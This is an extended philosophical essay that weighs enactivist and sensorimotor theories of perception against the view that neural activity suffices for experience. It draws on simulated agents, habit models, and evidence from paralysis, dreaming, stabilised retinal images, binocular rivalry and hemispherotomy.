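Buhrmann and colleagues use these equations to separate four meanings of "sensorimotor contingency". The *sensorimotor environment* is all the effects that motor commands could have on the input, whatever issues them. To find it, we delete the equation for dm/dt and let *m* vary freely, which often leaves a simple relation s = g(m) for each position of the body. For someone with a sponge between finger and thumb, the pressure on her fingertips rises as her grip closes, and she feels nothing when her fingers are further apart than the sponge is thick. Both facts are part of her sensorimotor environment. Anyone with similar hands and a similar sponge has the same sensorimotor environment,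 whatever their brain is doing.

The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths that *s* and *m* actually follow, from all the relevant starting points, once the deleted equation is restored. If the person tends to squeeze until the sponge resists strongly, let go until the pressure is light, and then squeeze again, that rhythm is part of her habitat. We couldn't have deduced it from the sensorimotor environment, which limits what she can do but doesn't determine what she does.

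A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps the agent do something. If the person wants to tell soft sponges from hard ones, her squeezing rhythm is a coordination, because her fingers travel farther into a soft sponge before they meet strong resistance. Brushing her fingertips over the surface would not be a coordination for this task. A faulty missile's stable but useless course would not be one either, though O'Regan and Noë had awkwardly attributed to the missile an "ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies.

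A *sensorimotor strategy* is an organisation of coordinations that the agent regularly uses because it is better by some standard, such as speed or accuracy. A worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day might squeeze each one once, while someone who has to be certain might squeeze each one five times. In later work the group also calls these organisations *schemes*, a term from the psychologist Jean Piaget.

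The familiar examples of sensorimotor laws, such as how an image shifts on the retina when the eye turns, describe only the sensorimotor environment, whereas mastery concerns the habitat, coordinations and strategies.

Buhrmann and colleagues illustrate all of these except strategies with a simulated agent that moves along a circular track and meets narrow and wide bell-shaped bumps. Its one sensor measures how close it is to whatever is directly in front of it, and its network receives only the rate at which this reading changes. One neuron, which also feeds back on itself, drives a motor neuron that sets the agent's velocity. The agent's task is to approach the peaks of narrow bumps and move away from wide ones. Because the bumps vary in height and position, the agent can't tell a narrow bump from a wide one by a single reading.

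The researchers chose the network's parameters by artificial evolution, and the best agent solved the task. It approaches both kinds of bump at the same steady speed. At a narrow bump it starts moving back and forth and gradually nears the peak, but it moves away from a wide one. To find out why, the researchers held the sensory input constant at many values and calculated the speed at which the network would settle. This was always about 0.6 in one direction or about 0.2 in the other, never zero, so the agent can stay near a peak only by switching between the two. At a narrow bump, the agent's movement changes the input before the network settles, and the network keeps shifting towards one speed and then the other. The slopes of a wide bump are gentler, and the network eventually settles on a speed that carries the agent away.

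The network would not produce this back-and-forth movement by itself. Buhrmann and colleagues conclude that the environment contributes as much to the pattern as the agent's internal dynamics do, which is right as an account of how the pattern arises. But according to the equation for dx/dt, the neural activity depends only on the starting state, the parameters and the input. If someone recorded the input at a narrow bump and fed it to the same network from the same starting state, the network would go through the same activity with no bump and no movement. The replay would be more fragile, because the input would no longer change in a way that helps correct a small disturbance in the network. The model is a clear example of the driving role, but it doesn't show that the loop has a constituting role in anything. The agent's parameters also stay the same while it encounters the bumps, so it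 resembles Clark's trained brain, with evolution as the trainer.

The model does suggest a different answer to a question that troubled both Noë and Seth, which is how movements that someone isn't making can affect what she experiences now. Buhrmann and colleagues argue that an agent's present state includes its tendencies, meaning where it is already heading and how it would respond if something changed. Its history has shaped these tendencies, and the agent doesn't need to represent them as predictions. This is a real alternative to stored predictions about possible movements. But the network's contribution to these tendencies depends on *x* and *θ*, which are in the agent's head, and the bump's contribution raises the same dispute as the slope in Di Paolo's argument about perceptual presence.

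### Learning as recovery from a breakdown

If people perceive by using skills they have already mastered, it is hard to explain how they come to perceive anything new. Without the right skill, they can't perceive an unfamiliar thing, so apparently they can't practise on it. In *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014) compare this to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how we can search for something if we don't know what it is. They reply that skill comes in degrees, and that a learner starts from a skill that nearly fits.

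The details come from Piaget. An agent *assimilates* something in its surroundings by using an existing skill to deal with it, and *accommodates* something new by changing a skill. *Equilibration* is the continuing process of assimilating and accommodating that keeps the agent's skills stable.

One of their examples is bouncing a ball. The player pushes the ball down, waits for it to come back, and absorbs the impact with her hand before she pushes again. Let A, B and C be the classes of movements and sensations that belong to these stages, and let A′, B′ and C′ be the corresponding behaviour of the ball and the floor. Her skill is then a cycle:

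A × A′ → B × B′ → C × C′ → A × A′

The cycle continues as long as two conditions hold. The *stability condition* is that, within each stage, what the player does and what the ball does keep each other within the usual range. The *transition condition* is that each stage leads to the next. If she picks up a much heavier ball, her usual push is too weak to keep it bouncing, and the stability condition fails. Piaget called this kind of disturbance an *obstacle*. If she steps onto a slope, she can push the ball as usual, but it bounces off to one side and the next stage doesn't follow. The transition condition fails, which Piaget called a *lacuna*, or gap.

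Di Paolo and colleagues describe accommodation as a change in parameters that closes the cycle again. Suppose that on the slope the player makes a new sideways movement b₁, which isn't in B, and the ball responds with b₁′. If this leads to C × C′, the cycle is complete. The class of movements that work at that stage has grown from B to B₁ = B ∪ {b₁}, and she can now bounce a ball on a slope. The return of the ball to her hand was the standard of success, so she didn't need a teacher to mark the movement as correct.

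Di Paolo and colleagues argue that the search for b₁ must involve some chance. If the player had a reliable way of restoring the cycle, she would have been able to cope all along, and the slope wouldn't really have disturbed her skill. This is partly true by definition, but they also have some evidence. Ivo Kohler studied people who wore distorting goggles for long periods and found that deliberate corrections to fast reaching movements did not last. Repeated and essentially random attempts gradually adjusted both the wearers' reaching and what they saw. Di Paolo and colleagues also cite a study by Kostrubiec and others of people learning a new pattern of movement, which suggests that the stability of a pattern can guide learning without any detection of errors. That study supports their account of skill, but it is about movement and not about how anything looked or felt.

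Learning of this kind has no natural end, because equilibration would be complete only if the agent were ready for every possible disturbance, which Di Paolo and colleagues regard as unattainable. Learning one skill can also change another. When a breastfed baby first gets a bottle, she adjusts the timing and force of her sucking, swallowing and breathing. With practice she acquires a separate skill for bottles, and how she feeds at the breast may change too.

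But Clark can accept all of this, because on this account the parameters need to change only when something goes wrong. While the ball bounces normally, both conditions hold and the player has nothing to accommodate, so she is just like the trained perceiver in Clark's argument. She may have to learn again a minute later, but that doesn't make learning part of what she experiences now.

Another example from Di Paolo and colleagues favours Clark. They imagine two agents that feed in exactly the same way, although one also has many other skills. They say that, on the sensorimotor approach, the more skilled agent may perceive much more richly while feeding. The stages of the two feeding loops are the same, so any such difference has to come from skills the agent isn't using at the time. The obvious place to look for these is its stored parameters.

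### A habit that lasts by being repeated

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) describes a loop whose parameters keep changing even when everything goes smoothly. The paper compares a habit to a path across a field. Walkers wear down the grass, the worn strip attracts more walkers, and the grass grows back if everyone stops using the path. In the model, a computer program takes the place of the grass, so a pattern of behavior grows stronger when it is repeated and fades when it is not.

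The program controls a simulated robot. The robot's *sensorimotor state* is the list of its current sensor and motor values, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the robot has one sensor and one motor, its state is a point in a square, and the point moves as the robot moves. The program records the point's path as a series of *nodes*. Each node has a position *p*, which is the state the robot was in, a velocity *v*, which is how that state was changing at the time, and a weight *k*, which starts at zero.

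At every moment, the program does the following:

1. It calculates how close each node is to the current state *z*, using d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000·|p − z|²)). The value is 1 at the node itself and almost 0 at a distance of 0.1.
2. It converts each node's weight into an influence, ω = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025·k)). A new node has an influence of 1. The influence approaches 2 as the weight rises and 0 as it falls.
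3. It adds up ω·d for all the nodes to find the density φ around the current state. If φ is less than 1, the state is unfamiliar and the program lays down a new node, which starts to steer the robot 10 time units later.
4. It changes each node's weight at the rate dk/dt = −1 + 10·d. The −1 makes every node fade steadily, and the other term strengthens it while the robot's state is nearby.
5. It changes the motor values μ at the rate dμ/dt = (1/φ) · Σ ω·d·(v + Γ), using only the motor parts of *v* and Γ, since a robot can't set its own sensors.

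In the last equation, *v* makes the robot repeat what it did before in a similar state. Γ pulls the robot back towards the node's position when it strays. The program removes any part of this pull that lies along *v*, so that the pull doesn't interfere with the movement the robot is repeating.

In their simplest experiment with a sensor, Egbert and Barandiaran put a robot on a line near a light. They made it move back and forth on one side of the light for 20 time units, then let the nodes control it. The robot kept moving in much the same way. When they returned it to its starting place at time 35, it soon resumed the same rhythm at the same distance from the light.

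They then trained two-wheeled robots with two light sensors to approach or avoid a light. The robots kept doing so for longer than the nodes from training would have remained effective without reinforcement. In a further experiment without training, they gave a robot 5,000 nodes produced by random walks, placed it at random positions and watched what it settled into. They sorted its paths by eye into five kinds, including a square with rounded corners around the light. In other runs, some habits caused their own end. One robot moved in tight circles that drifted towards the light until it reached states where different nodes controlled it.

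Egbert and Barandiaran's equations describe how a habit grows and fades. As an invented example, suppose a robot repeats a loop every 10 time units. In each round, its state spends 2 time units about 0.02 from a certain node, where *d* is about 0.8, and the other 8 too far away to affect the node. The node gains 10 × 0.8 × 2 = 16 in weight and loses 10, so its weight rises by 6 per round.

Suppose also that at one point in the loop this node pushes a motor value up by 0.1 per time unit, while an equally close node with a weight of zero pushes it down by the same amount. If Γ is zero at both nodes, the motor value changes at a rate of 0.1 × (ω − 1)/(ω + 1). After 50 rounds, an obstacle stops the robot from performing the loop.

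| Time | What has happened | Weight *k* | Influence ω | Change in motor value per time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The node is new | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | The robot has completed one round | 6 | 1.01 | +0.0004 |
| 500 | It has completed 50 rounds | 300 | 1.36 | +0.015 |
| 1,000 | It has been unable to perform the loop for 500 units | −200 | 0.76 | −0.014 |
| 2,000 | It has been unable to perform the loop for 1,500 units | −1,200 | 0.09 | −0.083 |

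At time 500, the stronger node steers the robot the habitual way, which brings the robot past the node again and strengthens the node further. By time 2,000, the node has almost no influence. Even if someone cleared the path, a newer, competing node would steer the robot in the other direction.

Egbert and Barandiaran insist that a habit includes both its nodes and the repeated behaviour that maintains them, so it doesn't exist "purely in the head". Their model shows that a pattern of behaviour can depend on being exercised to exist. This is a fairly modest result, because they wrote the fading into the equation for the nodes' weights. Experiments are needed to find out how fast a real skill fades, and people who haven't ridden a bicycle for years can usually still ride one.

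The model gives no reason to think that the robot experiences its habit, or that a copy with fixed parameters would lack any experience the original had. Egbert and Barandiaran considered such a copy. They drove two motors through a cycle for 20 time units, then plotted how the motor values would change if the nodes froze at that point, with no new nodes and no changes in weight. The frozen nodes still led the motors back to the cycle from a random starting state. In the invented example, one round changes the node's influence by less than 1 per cent, so freezing the nodes for a single round would hardly affect what the robot did. Freezing them for hundreds of time units would affect it more, because the habit would otherwise have strengthened or faded in that time.

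The robot with two motors had no sensors, so its cycle depended on the nodes and the motors, without feedback from its surroundings. By the same equations, the cycle would still have kept strengthening its own nodes. A pattern can therefore maintain itself this way without a sensorimotor loop. The robots that circled a light did need such a loop, but for their particular habits rather than for self-maintenance as such.

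### When a habit counts as autonomous

Enactivists are interested in this model because it seems to reproduce in behaviour something they find in living things. They call a system *autonomous* if its processes keep one another going. More exactly, its processes must form a set that is both closed and precarious. One process depends on another if it would run down without it. A set of processes is *closed* if every process in it depends on at least one other member and has at least one other member depending on it. The set is *precarious* if its processes would run down without this mutual support.

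The chemical reactions in a cell are the standard example. A single habit in Egbert and Barandiaran's model is a very small example, since the nodes steer the behaviour and the behaviour renews the nodes. *Coenhabiting Interpersonal Inter-Identities in Recurrent Social Interaction* quotes Barandiaran's later remark that a habit is "both the cause and the consequence of its own enactment". Habits can also support each other. Someone who cycles to work regularly practises mending punctures, and she could not keep cycling for long if she forgot how.

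On this view, autonomy also gives an agent standards, because some actions would preserve its network of habits and others would undermine it. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* reports the related idea that people prefer certain ways of doing things because they are habitual and comfortable, even when others would work equally well. These standards don't come directly from the need to stay alive. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit is enough for genuine autonomy or whether it requires a self-regulating network of them.

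A good reason to require more than one self-sustaining habit is that a single habit seems to be closed and precarious in the same way as a river and its bed, and hardly anyone thinks that rivers have experiences. Egbert and Barandiaran also compare their program to a river basin, which channels the water and is shaped by it. The bed would silt up without the flow, and the water would spread out without the bed.

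Enactivists usually add that an agent must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself going. The robot does something a little like this when Γ pulls it back to familiar states, but it doesn't respond when a habit is in danger of dying out. Even if a more complex robot did, that would leave open whether such autonomy is enough for experience or whether a living body is needed.

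### Training on a shorter timescale

The habit model is a problem for Clark only if he is committed to a learning phase that ends. In a system like this robot the parameters never become fixed, but a critic can restate the claim for an experience over a short interval, from time *t* to time *t* + Δ. The critic can say that the neural activity *X* and the parameter values during that interval are together enough for the experience. Everything the loop did to the parameters before *t* then counts as training, even if it happened a tenth of a second earlier.

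The critic can treat the parameters as fixed if they hardly change within the interval, as in a single round of the invented example, or include the whole course of their changes if they change considerably. Synapses, like neural firing, are inside the head, so neither case counts against neural sufficiency.

The critic may not even need a firm line between parameters and activity. Di Paolo and colleagues mention simulated networks that learn without any change in the strengths of their connections, because the effects of past input persist in their continuing activity. In such a network, part of what an observer would call learning is in *x* and not in *θ*. The critic can combine the two into one neural state and say that the course of this state is enough. (Researchers on artificial intelligence make a related distinction between training on a fixed dataset and *continual learning* from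 a changing stream of data, which Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, consider closer to enactive ideas.)

The restated claim is easier to defend but predicts less. If parameters that were set once are enough for an experience, a person should be able to have it long after the loop has stopped. Under the restated claim, she has it only while her neural state stays on the right course, which might not be long without the loop. The restated claim also makes it harder to separate training from driving. An input that strengthens a synapse for ten years trains the brain, and one whose effects are gone within a few milliseconds only drives it, but one that strengthens a synapse for half a second does some of both.

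The enactivist can reply that the critic has left out the most important point, that the parameters are changing *because* of what the agent is doing. A robot with frozen nodes behaves as before, but on Egbert and Barandiaran's definition it no longer has a habit, since its behaviour has stopped maintaining anything. If experience depended on this kind of self-maintenance, freezing the parameters could end the experience while behaviour and neural activity continued almost unchanged. The habit model allows this position to be stated clearly, but the claim that experience depends on self-maintenance is an extra premise. To test it, an experimenter would have to stop a person's synapses from changing for a second or two without disturbing her neural activity, and find out whether she noticed any difference.

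## Experience when the loop is cut, replayed or paralysed

Nobody can yet stop a person's synapses from changing for a second or two, but injuries, drugs, sleep and surgery interrupt other parts of the loop. People's experiences during these interruptions are the most direct evidence on whether experience requires an active loop at the time.

### People who cannot move

In 2006 Jesse Prinz listed injuries and diseases that take away movement but spare perception. The list, which Loughlin quotes, includes spinal cord injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles, the wasting of motor cortex in Lou Gehrig's disease, and damage to the parts of the parietal and frontal cortex that control action. Prinz concludes that "no motor deficits seem to undermine the ability to perceive".

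Each of these conditions breaks the loop in one place and leaves other parts working. A woman with a broken neck can still move her eyes, and every glance changes the image on her retina. If her eye muscles were paralysed instead, she could scan a page by moving her head. People with Lou Gehrig's disease usually keep control of their eyes long after they have lost control of their limbs. These cases are good evidence that no single kind of movement is necessary for perception, but they don't settle whether perception needs at least some movement.

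Locked-in syndrome is a harder case for the enactivist. A stroke or other injury in the brainstem cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles but leaves the patient awake. Most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking his left eyelid. If the loop constitutes experience, and experience shrinks in proportion to the movement lost, Bauby should have had very little experience left. An enactivist can answer that eye movements matter far more to seeing than leg movements do. This is plausible for seeing, but Bauby also wrote that his heels hurt, even though he couldn't move his feet.

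Drugs that block the junctions between nerves and muscles also paralyse the eyes. Kenneth Aizawa describes a surgical patient given such a drug who later recalled the pain of the incision, her surgeon's words and someone walking around her. But she had also received an anaesthetic, so paralysis was not the only unusual thing about her state, and it may not have been complete. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith and his colleagues published an experiment in which the colleagues gave Smith enough of a drug derived from curare to paralyse him completely, but no anaesthetic, and kept him breathing artificially. Afterwards he could report what they had said and done.

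Even Smith had some sensorimotor loops, because muscle-blocking drugs of this kind don't stop the muscles of the pupil or the heart. A paralysed person's pupil narrows in bright light, which reduces the light reaching the retina, so the pupil and retina form a small but complete loop. The brain also keeps adjusting the heartbeat and blood vessels and receiving signals about the results. Clark quotes a longer list of such exchanges from Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson, who mention that the sense of balance relies partly on blood pressure and the weight of the abdominal organs. A paralysed patient can turn her attention from her pain to the surgeon's voice, but this changes only how her brain responds to the voice, not the sound that reaches her ears, so it isn't a sensorimotor loop in the sense used here.

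An enactivist could therefore say that no living patient has ever been without a loop. But this reply gives up much of what made sensorimotor theory attractive. O'Regan and Noë explained the difference between hearing and seeing by the different ways sounds and images change as people move. Neither the pupil reflex nor the regulation of her blood pressure can explain why the patient heard her surgeon's words rather than saw them. These loops may help keep her conscious, but they carry no information about what he said.

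Paralysis is strong evidence that movements of the head and limbs don't constitute the experience of hearing, touch or pain. It isn't evidence against a driving role, because sounds and pressure still reached these people and could guide their neural activity. The evidence is weaker for seeing, since a patient whose eyes are closed or fixed on a ceiling has little to report. It also does little to rule out subtle changes in experience, because Smith could remember a conversation but might not have noticed if the voices had seemed slightly less present than usual.

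A fully paralysed person can describe her experience at the time only if somebody gives her a new way of acting, so it is hard to avoid relying on memory. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man with Lou Gehrig's disease who could no longer communicate even with his eyes. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his motor cortex, and he learned to raise and lower a tone by changing the firing of the neurons there. He then used the tone to choose letters and spell sentences. The sentences showed that he was aware, but by the time he produced them he had a new loop, which ran from his neurons through a loudspeaker to his ears. The dilemma about sensorimotor mastery also remains, because an enactivist who says the man had kept his practical knowledge all along is relying on something stored in the man's brain.

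### Dreams and stimulated brains

In paralysis, the brain still receives input from light, sound and touch. A dreamer receives hardly any such input, and nothing she does in the dream affects what reaches her senses. Yet she may see a street and hear someone calling her. A patient undergoing brain surgery may also have experiences without their usual causes. In Clark's examples, a surgeon's probe makes a patient hear the opening bars of a symphony or smell jasmine from an old holiday.

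People who think experience is in the head often appeal to such cases. Clark shares their view but rejects this argument for it. He points out that some of his experiences don't involve his auditory cortex, but it would be absurd to conclude that none do. He adds that experiences with an active body and the world "in the loop" far outnumber those without. Dreams and stimulation refute the claim that *every* experience needs an active loop. But the extended conscious mind thesis is only about *some* experiences, so an enactivist can accept that dreams take place in the head and still hold that seeing a real street does not.

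Clark is right about the logic, but dreams are still some evidence, and how much depends on how similar dreaming is to waking perception. In a 2018 study, Stephen LaBerge, Benjamin Baird and Philip Zimbardo tested this similarity with lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming and can carry out a plan made before sleep. The dreamers moved a thumb in the dream and followed it with their gaze. Their eyes moved smoothly, as they did when they followed a real thumb while awake. When they only imagined the thumb while awake, their eyes moved in small jumps. In this respect, dreaming resembles seeing more than imagining. An enactivist needs to claim that dreaming a thumb and seeing one have completely different vehicles, and this result makes that somewhat less likely.

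The result also shows that a dreaming brain can still issue the right commands to the eyes. In the notation for the walk round a tomato, the step from neural state *x* to movement *m* still works, but the steps that should bring back new input from a real thumb are missing. The driving role predicts that experience will drift wherever it normally depends on such input. Many dreamers do report that a line of print changes when they look away and back. With a real book, input from the page corrects the reader's brain each time she looks. Noë would take the instability of dreams to show that the world is part of stable experience, but a critic can explain it just as well as the loss of something that usually steadies neural activity.

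Electrical stimulation gives more control to the experimenter, who chooses when and where to apply the current. But the patient who hears the symphony is awake on an operating table, and may be talking to the surgeon and looking at the lights, so the current adds a tune to an experience that is already going on. This suggests that hearing the tune doesn't require its own sensorimotor loop, but not that the patient could be conscious without any engagement with her surroundings. Dreams are better evidence on whether that is possible, because sleep suspends most of this engagement for minutes at a time. In both cases, the brain still interacts with the rest of a living body.

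### Images that fade when they stop moving

One of the best examples for enactivism also comes from vision, the fading images that Noë cites. Even when someone stares at a dot, her eyes tremble and drift slightly. In the early 1950s, Robert Ditchburn and Bernard Ginsborg in Britain, and Lorrin Riggs and colleagues in the United States, cancelled the effect of these movements. They attached a small mirror to a contact lens and used it to make a projected image follow the eye. Lines and edges faded within seconds.

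Training alone can't explain why the image disappears so quickly. But the image returns if the experimenter makes it flicker or jiggles it, even though the viewer's own movements still have no effect on it.

The blood vessels at the front of the retina cast shadows on the receptors behind them. The shadows move with the eye, so people don't normally see them. When an optometrist moves a bright light at the side of the eye during an examination, the shadows shift, and the patient, who may be keeping still, suddenly sees a pattern like the branches of a tree.

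Evidently, the visual system needs change at the receptors, and the eye's own movements usually supply it, which is the driving role defined at the start. If the loop had a constituting role here, we would expect a change that the viewer didn't produce to be a poor substitute for one that she did. The flickering image may still look different from one she explores with her eyes, as an enactivist might reply, but the disappearance of the image doesn't support this claim.

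When the image fades, the viewer also sees the colour or brightness of the surrounding area spread over its place, rather than going blind or seeing a hole. Someone who identifies the experience with neural activity can easily explain this, since the receptors stop signalling an edge and the brain treats the area as uniform. She would also expect a fully paralysed patient staring at a motionless ceiling to lose sight of it, so a patient's report of this would not be evidence for enactivism either.

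### Controlling a picture or watching a replay

When a person moves, their sensory input usually changes, and the changes are connected to their actions. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the changes and removing the connection.

Binocular rivalry gives enactivists something to measure. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one for a few seconds, then the other, in alternation. The picture they see is called dominant and the other suppressed. This is a problem for any view that the loop alone determines experience, because the experience changes while the pictures and the viewer's control over them stay the same. Enactivists can accept this because they count neural activity as part of what constitutes experience.

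Maruya, Yang and Blake (2007), in *Voluntary Action Influences Visual Competition*, showed observers a sphere of moving dots in one eye and a moving striped pattern in the other (diagram reproduced in Bownds, 2007) while the observers moved a computer mouse. When the motion of one stimulus matched the observers' hand movements, that stimulus stayed visible longer and came back sooner after disappearing. Further measurements ruled out the possibility that this happened because the observers knew which condition they were in.

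The second result is more surprising because a suppressed stimulus is invisible, so the observer's brain must have registered the match between her hand and the dots before she saw them. A loop can therefore run without the person experiencing what she is controlling. For a few seconds she saw only stripes, even though her hand was controlling the dots and their motion was reaching her eye. O'Regan and Noë could say that she wasn't yet using this control in thinking or planning, which they also require for awareness. But then the loop alone is not enough, and her becoming aware of the dots is mainly explained by whatever makes them available for thought.

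How long someone sees the sphere shows which stimulus won the competition, but not whether a sphere she controls looks different from one she doesn't.

Attention is another possible explanation. In *Endogenous attention prolongs dominance durations in binocular rivalry* (Chong, Tadin and Blake, 2005), people saw a stimulus for longer when they attended to it, even though they did not control it. Trying to keep seeing a picture can also make it last longer. In *Double dissociation of the effects of volitional control on perceptual selection*, twelve participants tried to keep seeing the picture shown to one eye, and it lasted on average 0.55 seconds longer in one case and 0.89 seconds longer in another. These effects were fairly large (0.73 and 1.04 standard deviations), but only the second remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When participants tried to keep seeing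 a pattern that the brain had to assemble from parts of both eyes' pictures, it lasted only 0.14 or 0.22 seconds longer, and neither difference was significant.

These effects don't seem to come from changes in the input. The review *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* describes experiments by Leon Lack that ruled out eye movements, blinks, focusing and pupil changes as explanations for willed control. It also reports that people have weaker control over rivalry than over the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two orientations. A person can therefore change what she sees to some extent without changing her sensory input, which is easier to explain if experience depends on neural activity.

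Attention could explain some of the effect of moving the mouse. Someone who moves her hand left may attend to leftward motion in general, and this might help a stimulus moving left even while she can't see it. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare control in the usual and reverse directions.

Experiments in virtual reality have compared live control of an object with a replay of its motion. They used *continuous flash suppression*, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep an object shown to the other eye invisible, often for several seconds. Participants turned unfamiliar three-dimensional objects using three interlocking cogs, and the experimenters measured how long each object took to become visible. Objects became visible sooner when they responded live than when participants saw a replay. Reversing the direction in which the object responded made no difference,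 so attention to one direction of motion is unlikely to explain the result.

Participants in this experiment had to say how the object was moving, and those turning it themselves might have answered sooner by sensing their own hand movements. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Participants could move the objects more freely and had to identify the kind of object, which they couldn't infer from their hand movements. Live objects again broke through faster. But breakthrough times still measure when a person can answer a question about the object, and she may answer sooner because she decides sooner. They also don't measure how the object looks to her once she sees it.

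*Investigating the role of sensorimotor spatial dependencies in shaping conscious access* tested whether *learning* the rule of control has a similar effect. Participants practised turning fully visible objects that moved in the same direction as their hand, in the opposite direction, at right angles to it, or in random directions. Between these sessions, they viewed stationary objects under flash suppression. The researchers expected objects that had followed a learnable rule to break through faster than those that had moved at random. Participants found same-direction motion easiest to control, followed by opposite, right-angle and random motion. But breakthrough times did not differ significantly in the planned analysis, and a further analysis found no benefit for participants who had mastered the controls better.

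These experiments suggest that the live connection between movement and input affects how soon people see something, while knowledge of the exact rule matters little. This is a problem for the idea that experience depends mainly on stored mastery, whether an enactivist or a critic such as Seth holds it. But the failure to find a difference is weak evidence, because the objects in the second task didn't move, so participants couldn't use what they had learned. Also, even the randomly moving objects started and stopped with the participant's hand during practice, so no group practised with a recording.

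The driving role predicts the advantage of live control. A recording may provide the same kind of visual motion, but that motion no longer matches the information the participant's brain has about her own movements. Her neural activity therefore differs, as it did in the mice whose running no longer moved the walls. An enactivist can also predict that live control will make a difference. Neither rivalry nor flash suppression holds neural activity constant, so these experiments can't decide between enactivism and the driving role.

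### A hemisphere with no connections

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in children, cuts far more of the sensorimotor loop than paralysis or dreaming does. Paralysis leaves sensory input in place, and a dreaming brain still controls a living body. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect the diseased cortex, which may be an entire hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. The tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply, but it no longer receives signals from the eyes, ears or skin or sends commands to the muscles. In some patients, fibres that carry smell remain intact.

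The child wakes up and can talk about her experiences, which depend on the hemisphere that is still connected, but nobody can question the disconnected one. In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue might be an "island of awareness", with experiences, perhaps something like dreams, that nobody else could detect. This cortex developed while the child moved and looked around, so earlier turns of the loop helped to train it. If trained cortex with the right activity is enough for experience, the isolated hemisphere could in principle have experiences.

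The first evidence came from brain scans of two children, reported in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020). Activity in different areas of the isolated hemisphere still rose and fell together, as it does in an intact brain, although blood flow was lower. A computer program trained to classify scans classified the pattern as similar to that of patients in a minimally conscious state. A later study of more patients found that all the usual networks had survived, including the *default mode network*, which is often active when people daydream. The researchers took this as a sign of a possible island of awareness. But the same networks can survive in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma, so their presence is poor evidence of experience.

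In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, instead analysed electrical activity recorded from the scalps of ten awake children. The recordings date from up to a year before surgery and from about seven months to three years after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of the brain in the other three. The researchers excluded all stretches with epileptic discharges.

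Their main measure was the *spectral exponent*, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If P(f) is the power at frequency *f*, then approximately

log P(f) = a + b log f,

and the exponent is *b*. If *b* is −2, doubling the frequency reduces the power to a quarter, and if *b* is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent means that slow waves make up more of the signal. The exponent usually becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, and it stays close to waking values in people who are conscious but can't respond, such as locked-in patients.

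After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly in the connected hemisphere. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep, the connected hemisphere resembled a waking brain, while the disconnected cortex resembled a brain between the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest. This sleep-like activity lasted for months or years.

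The resemblance wasn't complete. The slow waves were smaller and longer than in healthy sleep, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that need the thalamus. Activity in the diseased cortex had been slightly slower than on the other side before the operation, so surgery doesn't explain every abnormality.

Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Slow waves on the scalp reflect brief periods when cortical neurons stop firing, and many researchers think these periods prevent the complex exchanges that consciousness requires. In one large survey, people woken from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time and some experience, however vague, the rest of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, however, are conscious even though their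 brains produce strong slow waves while they are awake. The conclusion is a reasonable judgement of what is likely, but one hemisphere might be an exception that nobody could detect.

An enactivist may see this as the result she has been waiting for. Cortex that had years of training lost its loop, and its activity came to look like that of an unconscious brain. But the operation cuts three kinds of connection at once:

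- the pathways that carry sensory signals in and motor commands out, and so make the loop possible;
- the pathways from the brainstem and thalamus that keep the cortex awake;
- the fibres that join the two hemispheres.

The third kind is the easiest to rule out as the cause, because the healthy hemisphere lost these fibres too and stayed awake. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports further evidence from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main bridge between the hemispheres. During sleep, slow waves crossed between their hemispheres less often, but the loss of the bridge was not enough to let one hemisphere sleep while the other stayed awake.

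The other two are much harder to separate, because sensory signals and the signals that keep the cortex awake both reach it from below, largely through the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues think the loss of input from below is the main cause of the slow waves. In ordinary sleep, slow waves appear when the brainstem's arousal systems become less active. They also appear in slices of cortex in a dish, and when experimenters cut a piece of an animal's cortex off from its surroundings or silence the thalamus. Cortical circuits therefore seem to produce slow waves when input from below doesn't prevent them.

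The earlier cases suggest that arousal matters more than the loop. Smith could hardly move, but his arousal systems were working and he remained aware. Someone in a vivid dream gets very little useful input from the world, but in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, parts of her brainstem keep the cortex in a state much like waking. Both had experiences with almost no loop through the world. The isolated hemisphere differs from them most clearly because it has lost its arousal. This comparison is indirect, since Smith could still hear and a dreamer's body still sends signals to her brain.

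An experimenter could test the explanation more directly in an animal by supplying isolated cortex with the chemicals it normally receives from the brainstem. If wake-like activity returned without any sensory signals, the loss of arousal would explain the slow waves. If it didn't, regular sensory input might also be needed. That would still be compatible with the driving role, because the input might only keep neural activity in the right state.

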